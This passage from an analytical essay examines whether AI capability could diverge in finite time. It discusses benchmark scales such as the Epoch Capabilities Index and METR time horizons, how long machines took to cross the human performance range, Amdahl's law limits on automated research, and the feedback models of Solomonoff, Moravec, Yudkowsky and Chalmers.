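Computing power per dollar, which Moravec and Kurzweil plotted, has a proper unit, because operations can be counted and one computer can perform twice as many per second as another. Getting from operations to intelligence is harder. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers. He also imagines a simulated world that runs faster and faster along with all its inhabitants, who would notice only that the outside world was slowing down. More computing power improves decisions only when a program makes good use of it, and Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems many programs stop improving well short of the best possible performance.

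Effective compute, the measure on Aschenbrenner's chart, also counts better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. They conclude that this could produce linear or exponential growth in capabilities, or anything in between.

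The figure for algorithms is also very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. But its results for three families of Llama models range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. It also assumes that the saving is the same for small and large models, because there was too little data to test this.

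### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark measures what systems can do on a fixed set of tasks, and the usual score is the percentage that a system gets right. No score can exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten however much the systems improve. Scores near either end also hide large differences. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

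Even in the middle of the range, percentages are hard to convert into amounts of intelligence. A commenter on Felten's post imagined scoring 50% on a maths test while a classmate scored 75%, and asked whether the classmate was 50% smarter. She got half as many answers wrong, which might make her twice as good. Her odds of answering correctly were three to one, compared with even odds for the commenter, which might make her three times as good. Felten thought that error rates were a clear natural measure for tasks such as image recognition. They have a practical meaning, but a fall in errors from 2% to 1% doesn't show how much more intelligent a system has become.

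Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, it scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

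The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D, or doubling every C and D while halving every slope, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the published ECI.

GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI. In the original units, the gap is 35% or 46%, depending on the version of Sonnet. These percentages are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The ECI's growth rate is meaningless for the same reason, since calculating it requires dividing by the current level. Comparing the number of points gained this year and last year is meaningful, and shows whether the ECI's line is straight or bends upward.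 *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to build a price index for AI services, and notes that the arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the index.

A straight line on the ECI is no better evidence of the true shape of progress than a straight line in Elo. Each extra unit of C multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, much as each extra 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning. e^C would therefore fit the scores equally well, and it grows exponentially when C rises in a straight line. Ho and colleagues found a similar exponential relationship between C and METR's time horizons. A horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), so each extra unit of C makes it about 40 times longer. They estimate that the leading models gain a steady 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a horizon that grows 7.6 times longer each year.

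A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

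### Time horizons and universal intelligence

METR's time horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs for a task, so it has a natural unit and a natural zero. A two-hour task takes that person twice as long as a one-hour task, but it isn't clear that a model needs twice the intelligence to do it. Copying out a long list may take hours and still require less intelligence than finding the flaw in a proof, which may take an expert ten minutes. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes and on the success rate required, and it is shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

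The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from a definition of intelligence instead of a set of tests. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

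V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a limit. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) sets this limit at 1, and the overall score lies between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward across all the environments it might be in.

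No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can measure Υ or build AIXI. Legg shows that under this definition Deep Blue would score lower than a program that can learn only to predict endless strings of zeros or endless strings of ones, because those environments are much simpler than chess. K also depends on the computer one chooses to run the programs on, so a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

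A curve with a vertical asymptote is impossible on this axis because nothing can score above 1. That limit is part of the definition. Legg capped the total reward to keep the sums finite without having to choose how much to discount later rewards. The cap is not a measure of how much room for improvement exists in the world. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale but does not rule it out. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top could still decide which agents survive or gain power.

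### What a change of scale can do to an asymptote

The first premise is weak because each candidate measure leaves out something important or has an arbitrary unit. But the claim that intelligence diverges in finite time doesn't require a single correct scale. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures diverges by a given date, so does the other.

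If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, and the reverse is also true. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) and its logarithm both go to infinity at t = 1, although the logarithm is only about 14 when the hyperbola reaches a million. An exponential is finite at every date, and so is the double exponential made by exponentiating it. Switching between Elo and playing strength, or between C and e^C, therefore cannot create or remove an asymptote.

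Super-exponential growth is much less robust to a change of scale. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. The same progress can therefore be super-exponential, exponential or linear, depending on the scale.

The value of r depends on the scale too. If A grows with r = 2, its square root grows with r = 3 and its square with r = 1.5. All three values are above 1, and the curves diverge on the same date. But a published estimate of r means little without the scale used to measure it.

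The rule fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I equals the time t, so it improves steadily and reaches perfect play, I = 1, at t = 1. If someone measures the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score goes to infinity at t = 1, although it plays the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a rise of 0.001 on it is always a tiny improvement, and he concludes that this infinity probably wouldn't be a real intelligence explosion.

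Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. The first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, contained one at the event horizon. Decades later, physicists established that it disappears in other coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates, so physicists call it essential. Ord applies this distinction to measures of AI.

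### A time horizon that goes to infinity

Ord illustrates the distinction with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, and that this rate rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
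| 0 | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 50 | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 20 | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with r = 2. An analyst who saw only those numbers could correctly predict that they would go to infinity in month 10. But the system's reliability follows a straight line throughout, and all that happens in month 10 is that the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task.

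The asymptote appears only if reliability reaches 100%. If the number of failures halved every month, the system would never become perfect, and the average number of tasks per failure would double every month, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The ECI could produce a similar artefact. Its formula gives a score of 100% only when capability, C, is infinite, so the best fit for a model that got every question right on every benchmark would be an infinite C. Ho and colleagues prevent this by penalising large values in their fit, and harder benchmarks would bring the scores back below 100%.

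Ord compares METR's time horizon to the mean time between failures. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, with hours measured by how long a skilled person would take. If that chance is 10%, the model's time horizon, the task length it has a 50% chance of finishing, is about 7 hours. If the chance is 1%, the horizon is 69 hours, and if it is 0.1%, about 690 hours. The horizon becomes infinite when the chance falls to zero, which Ord takes to mean only that the system can do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark perfectly, however long they are.

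A model that notices and repairs most of its mistakes could have a 60% chance of success on tasks of any length. Its horizon at 50% success would then be infinite, even though it would still fail four tasks out of ten.

A system with an infinite horizon could also lack abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as creativity, continual learning, or learning from few examples. Other systems might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computation. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

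## What the human-level line marks

The horizontal line on the chart lets readers compare machines with something familiar. It also marks the level at which growth starts to follow a different law, because machines take over the research that improves them. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses the line in both ways. It describes an imaginary extended IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. It also mentions researchers' warnings that progress could reach a critical mass around human level and then accelerate.

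Redrawing the human-level line at the level of a chimpanzee or of Einstein would not change how fast machines improve. In chess, human level was only a point of comparison, because a program that plays superhuman chess is no better at writing chess programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, gives a 1957 program a beginner's Elo rating of about 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human before or since, after an average gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program stood at 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. The 1957 figure comes from a graph by Moravec with no stated source, but even with a large error in it, the ratings would show no sharp turn in 2006.

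The argument for a vertical turn needs only the threshold, the point where a machine can do AI research at the level of today's specialists. Good's definition, a machine that beats every human at everything intellectual, is stricter than his conclusion requires, since a system that can't drive a car or judge a poem could still start the research feedback. Average human ability would not be enough, because the average person can't do AI research. In Urban's story, the machine begins to improve itself at the level of the village idiot, but no human at that level could contribute to the work.

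### The width of the human range

People differ in ability, so human level is a range. Its width affects how much time passes between the first machine that matches an ordinary person and the first that matches a good AI researcher.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the range of human intelligence is very narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he draws a scale with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and he thinks any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments compared with the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should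 be far off to the right. Yudkowsky replies by appealing to the planet-sized minds of science fiction, and he admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence. Even if such minds are possible, they would show only that the scale extends far above Einstein, not how long machines need to get from the village idiot to him.

The similarity of human brains doesn't show that a machine matching the least capable human would soon match the smartest. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to repair, because it already has nearly all of a fast car's design. An inventor whose first car has just reached the same slow speed may be two centuries from building a rocket car. Similarly, the smartest humans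 may be better copies of a shared design. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet nobody expected machines that had matched dead humans to quickly surpass living ones.

She adds an evolutionary reason for caution. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so a population could vary a good deal in intelligence however hard it is to improve the basic design. The differences between people, whether large or small, are therefore weak evidence about the difficulty of AI. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reaches the same conclusion, although it gives examples of large differences. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants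 scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts notes that training and other skills may account for part of these gaps.

A more direct approach is to look at how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | about level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
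| Go | beginner, before 1987 | top-ranked player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | just below expert, 1996 | expert, 2016 | about 20 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The dates for when AI crossed the human range are less precise than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and ends with a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years because Go programs did not play in tournaments then. AI Impacts gives the StarCraft figure as a round number. Johnson's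 *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* puts the last stretch before expert level at about ten years, but the dates it gives are twenty years apart.

The three-year case also rests on little data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five people who tried the task informally, with a median error rate of 19%. Its figure for a trained person, 5.1%, comes from one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. Programs' error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. The human range on this task may be narrow because few people have practised it seriously, whereas chess masters train for decades.

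These cases count against the idea that machines always cross the human range almost instantly. But the crossing time depends on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range. Computers took 49 years to gain the roughly 2,100 Elo points between beginner and superhuman chess, and at ten times that pace they would have taken about five. Most of the slow cases are board games, and all of them come from a period when humans did the research. AI Impacts acknowledges that self-improving machines could cross the range much faster.

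### Uneven abilities and the crossing date

Even four of these tasks don't give a clear date for human level. Machines reached the top of the human range in draughts in 1994, chess in 2006, ImageNet in 2015 and Go in 2017. The average is 2008, nine years before machines beat the best Go player. If human level means the last of the four, the date is 2017, when the best chess programs were already about 600 Elo points above any human. A longer list would spread the dates further. Some tasks also lack a clear starting date because some programs, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, have competed only against experts.

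Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of changes across science and technology might be a more accurate picture than a single transformative step at human level. The AI results listed in their report include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 flagship model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped solve long-open problems. These are largely the company's own reports, but very few humans could do comparable work, so a chart of mathematical ability would have to put the best systems of 2026 above nearly everyone.

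AI research requires other skills as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, though they can't yet design their own successors without help. AI agents are models that use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. In experiments summarised by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents did better than humans on two-hour research-engineering tasks but had lower success rates on eight-hour tasks. Both kinds of task have a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

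Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on less measurable research. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so they could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that signals when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for running experiments on graphics chips. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper scored 2 (reject) and the other scored 1 (strong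 reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents discarded them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours. After several failed attempts at the detector, one agent argued that no such detector could exist. Another copy of the model accepted neither paper across fifteen rounds of review, yet the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than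 half of the $3,000 unspent. A further run on the detector question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, had much the same failings, except that it spent all its money in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders were co-authors of the study who had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities at AI research the company had deliberately limited, and they did not test GPT-6 Astra. Their result is good evidence that engineering skill and research judgement don't always go together, but much weaker evidence about the best systems available by October 2026. They also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies needs open-ended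 judgement, and much of it may consist of improving well-defined scores.

### The speed-up from partial automation

Automating the engineering but not the rest of research can greatly speed up the whole, but only to a limit. Suppose machines do a share f of the work instantly, while people do the remainder at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 100(1 − f) days, so research runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows the speed-up if machines work at ten times human speed instead.

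| Share automated | Days left from a 100-day project, if machines are instant | Speed-up with instant machines | Speed-up with machines at 10 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | unlimited | 10 |

The share f is measured in working time. If machines take over nine tasks out of ten but people spent half their time on the tenth, f is only 50% and the speed-up is a factor of 2.

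Suppose f rises by ten percentage points a year. If machines do their tasks instantly, research runs twice as fast as at the start after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. The first five years produce about seven years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the next four produce about sixteen. The curve steepens gradually for most of the decade and sharply only as machines take over the last human tasks.

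The formula gives an infinite speed in year ten only because it assumes that machines take no time. If machines work at ten times human speed, full automation makes research only ten times as fast, unless the machines keep getting faster. Even with instant machines, research speed becomes infinite only if the human share reaches zero at a definite date. If that share halves every year instead, research speed doubles every year but always stays finite.

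*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes milestones at which AI systems speed up research 5, 25 and 250 times. Under the formula, those speed-ups require machines to do at least 80%, 96% and 99.6% of the original work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* treats this level of automation as a central assumption behind the scenario's early dates. A reply in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of that post, argues that the milestones already allow for bottlenecks. A "superhuman coder", for example, must beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one that would otherwise hold up the rest. That answers the objection to the size of the speed-up but makes the milestone harder to reach, so the disagreement becomes about when machines will master the tasks that are hardest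 to automate.

Another reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas researchers can reorganise the work around what machines do well. A laboratory with cheap AI engineers that can run around the clock might try a thousand experiments where a human team would have had to choose ten, and so need less of the judgement that machines lack. This works best where a score shows which change helped. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at one such task, speeding up the training of small language models.

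*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a formula that allows for such substitution. If machines can do a share α of research tasks and have unlimited computing power, the most research that people and machines can produce together is

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the human research effort, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit rises from 5 to 25 times the human effort at 80% automation, and from 20 to 400 times at 95%. Reorganisation can therefore raise the limit greatly, but the limit stays finite as long as people must do any of the tasks. Replacing judgement with many more experiments also uses more computing power, which may be scarce.

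Machines might also learn the missing judgement, and a reliable AI judge of research could help train better AI researchers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, although they gave more weight to minor ones. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject most of what they read.

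*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It puts productivity gains to date below the level that would trigger one, but expects newer systems to be approaching that level. Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were more doubtful. They gave an 18% chance that, if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, six years' worth of AI progress would then happen in two. That would be a threefold speed-up, which under Amdahl's law requires only 67% automation.

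## Faster machines and shorter research cycles

The oldest argument for a vertical asymptote supposes that machines doing AI research would develop faster computers and then run on them, so each improvement would shorten the wait for the next. Machines that took over all AI research but never got faster would speed it up only once. If the argument is right, it supports both the fourth premise, that the growth rate rises with the level already reached, and the fifth, that it rises fast enough for the curve to diverge.

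### Each doubling in half the time

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, a message to a mailing list, announced an essay containing the best-known form of the argument. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the essay's opening lines. In the first line, computing speed doubles every two years; in the second, every two years of work; and in the third, every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the workers experience them. These are equivalent for human engineers but not for researchers who are programs running on the computers they improve, because a program running twice as fast does two years of work in one calendar year.

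Suppose such researchers match humans in year 0.

| Doubling | Subjective years of work | Calendar years | Date of completion | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16 |
| Tenth | 2 | 0.004 | 3.996 | 1,024 |

The completion dates of the doublings approach year 4 but never pass it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The speed at each completion lies on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), where t is the date in years. This total of four years applies if researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster computers. If they adopted every small improvement immediately, their speed would follow the hyperbola with r = 2 and diverge after 2.9 years.

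Yudkowsky combined the series with an estimate of the brain's processing power and got a date of 2021. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and notes in a footnote that the essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date or the reasoning from hardware trends. The failed date counts against the estimate of when machines would match humans, but it doesn't test the series, which starts only once they have.

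### Solomonoff's two equations

Ray Solomonoff, a researcher on the mathematics of inductive inference, had published a fuller model eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the point where machines are about to join the human computer scientists as their equals. Two equations describe what happens next:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

- t is the time in years from the start.
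- c is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on machines. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- A is a constant, (ln 2)/4 or about 0.173.

(Solomonoff's A is not a level of intelligence, and his R has nothing to do with the returns exponent r.)

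In the first equation, the community grows by the money spent on machines times x, the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant of proportionality, A, so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years, roughly the pace of his day. A community of size 2 would double it every two years.

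To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. Time drops out, leaving dx/dc = Ac/R. Adding up the changes from c = 1 and x = 1 gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

and putting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows only by what the budget R buys at the starting price. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth closely follows the hyperbola with r = 2. For any positive R, the community therefore becomes infinite at a finite date.

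| R | Years of spending, at the starting price, to match the human community | Solomonoff's time to infinity (years) | Exact integration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His times are too high by about 2% at most. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

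Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so that 10,000 such machines, his figure for the community, would cost $100 billion. At one halving every four years the price would fall to $100 million in 40 years. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and an infinite community about 11 years later, which would be around 2036. The path to it is very uneven:

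| Size of the community (c) | Years from the start | Computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 870,000 |

If the price of computing had kept halving every four years regardless of what the machines did, the same budget would have made the community only about 4.3 times as large after 11 years, so the rest of the growth comes from the feedback.

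Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, because infinities of this kind in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinite point approaches. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing, since past falls had needed radically new technologies such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technologies for several more orders of magnitude, but had only faith that others would follow. He still thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years was very likely. In his model, that requires computing to become about 8,700 times cheaper, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace. A reduction of that size is within the range he thought foreseeable technologies could cover, but it would happen within 11 years only if a larger community of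 researchers shortened the halving time in proportion.

Solomonoff added that the hardware to match one human brain might cost 3 to 10 times his estimate, but that the machine needed to match the whole community might be smaller than he had assumed by at least the same factor, and probably by much more. He thought one large machine whose parts share everything in full detail should be much more productive than the same computing power divided among separate scientists who can only talk to each other. But it is at least as plausible that extra researchers add less and less.

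### How weak the feedback can be

Yudkowsky and Solomonoff both assume that a fixed amount of research multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) examines how far that assumption can be weakened and still produce an asymptote. He writes W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, in units that make all the constants equal to 1. He begins with V = e^W, reasoning that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better sorting method, a better processor layout and a smaller transistor each double what a computer gets done, together they multiply it by eight.

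If only humans add to knowledge, at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t. This is Moore's law in its loose sense, the regular doubling of computing power. If only computers add to it, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V, and V is a hyperbola. Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture in which humans keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

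In the mixed case, computing power grows almost indistinguishably from an ordinary exponential for most of its history before the asymptote at t = 0. If human researchers alone would double computing power every two years, then the mixed case is only 5% above the human-only level 8.7 years before the asymptote, and 58% above it 2.9 years before. Machines contribute as much as humans exactly two years before the asymptote.

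Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. He tried weaker laws and found that the asymptote remains if V grows as e to the square root of W, or even to its fourth root. If V = W, growth is only exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gets exponential growth from the linear law, as *SingularityisNear Appendix* sets out. To Moravec's surprise, V = W² is enough to produce an asymptote. He pictured this as a world in which the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

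The square law is a weak assumption. While humans do all the research, W = t, so V = W² means that computing power grows as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls every year. Computing power would still diverge once computers did the research. Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any power above 1 is enough.

The same threshold appears if each generation of machines builds the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years to produce the second. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, they take 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 years and so on, and the total stays below 3.3 years however many generations there are.

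This argument assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Hal Finney, who had presented similar mathematics, doubted that this could last. In a passage quoted by Hanson (1999) in *Re: Hans Moravec*, he expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Moravec's equations do not settle how much a given amount of research achieves as the easy discoveries run out, which is an empirical question.

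### Faster minds and better minds

In these models the machines become faster or more numerous, but not smarter. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which faster processors lead to faster designers and a shorter design cycle, from the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. He regards the two as logically independent. A civilisation could think ever faster without having any thought that a patient human could not have had. Each generation of machines could also be more intelligent than the last but still take two years to build.

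Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2008. He pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95% of human genetic material, but a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. He thought that models of faster researchers left out the difficult and interesting part of the subject, which is what better-designed minds could do.

Chalmers points out that the speed and intelligence explosions work well together. In his example, each machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two subjective years, and this continues indefinitely. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. The asymptote comes entirely from the increasing speed. With the same 10% gains and a fixed two-year cycle, intelligence would double about every 14.5 years, which is ordinary exponential growth.

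In the combined case, the machines' speed must grow much faster than their intelligence. After ten generations, with a day or two left of the four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent. They become a hundred times as intelligent in the forty-ninth generation, which would have to take less than a quarter of a microsecond. Light travels about 67 metres in that time. If a generation includes making any new hardware, the model fails long before then.

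Chalmers agrees that physics rules out an endless series. He argues that speed and intelligence might still approach the limits physics sets, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to those limits. His argument supports a large rise above human level but leaves open how steep the rise would be, which depends on what a research cycle involves besides thinking.

### What limits the engineers

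Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so the history of chips should show some of this feedback. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, thought the feedback was weak. The essay was part of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how fast AI might improve itself. Hanson doubted that the process would be as sudden as Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of a feedback by changing the level by hand and looking at the effect on the rate of progress. Suppose that in 2008 the engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998, or that someone gave them sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time of about 18 months would become 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He believed that computing power was not what limited the engineers, since Intel probably spent far less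 on it than on salaries and factories.

He contrasted this with an imaginary world in which the engineers, their customers and the rest of the economy are all programs running on the chips that the factories produce. If research in the human world gives computers a speed of e^t, and what matters is really the time the researchers experience, y, then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where C is the date of the asymptote. Chips from six doublings ahead would now make progress 64 times faster, so this feedback passes the test. Even a stall would hardly matter. If researchers running at 64 times human speed needed ten subjective years to get past some obstacle, the delay in calendar time would be eight weeks.

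Yudkowsky observes that the historical record fits progress per calendar year and progress per subjective year equally well, because a subjective year lasts one calendar year for human engineers. Choosing between them requires knowing what the engineers have to wait for. His imaginary world, which he calls not the tiniest bit realistic, avoids the problem by assuming that the researchers' robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. If the robots and sensors lagged behind, he writes, their rate of improvement would have to replace the chips' rate in the equation.

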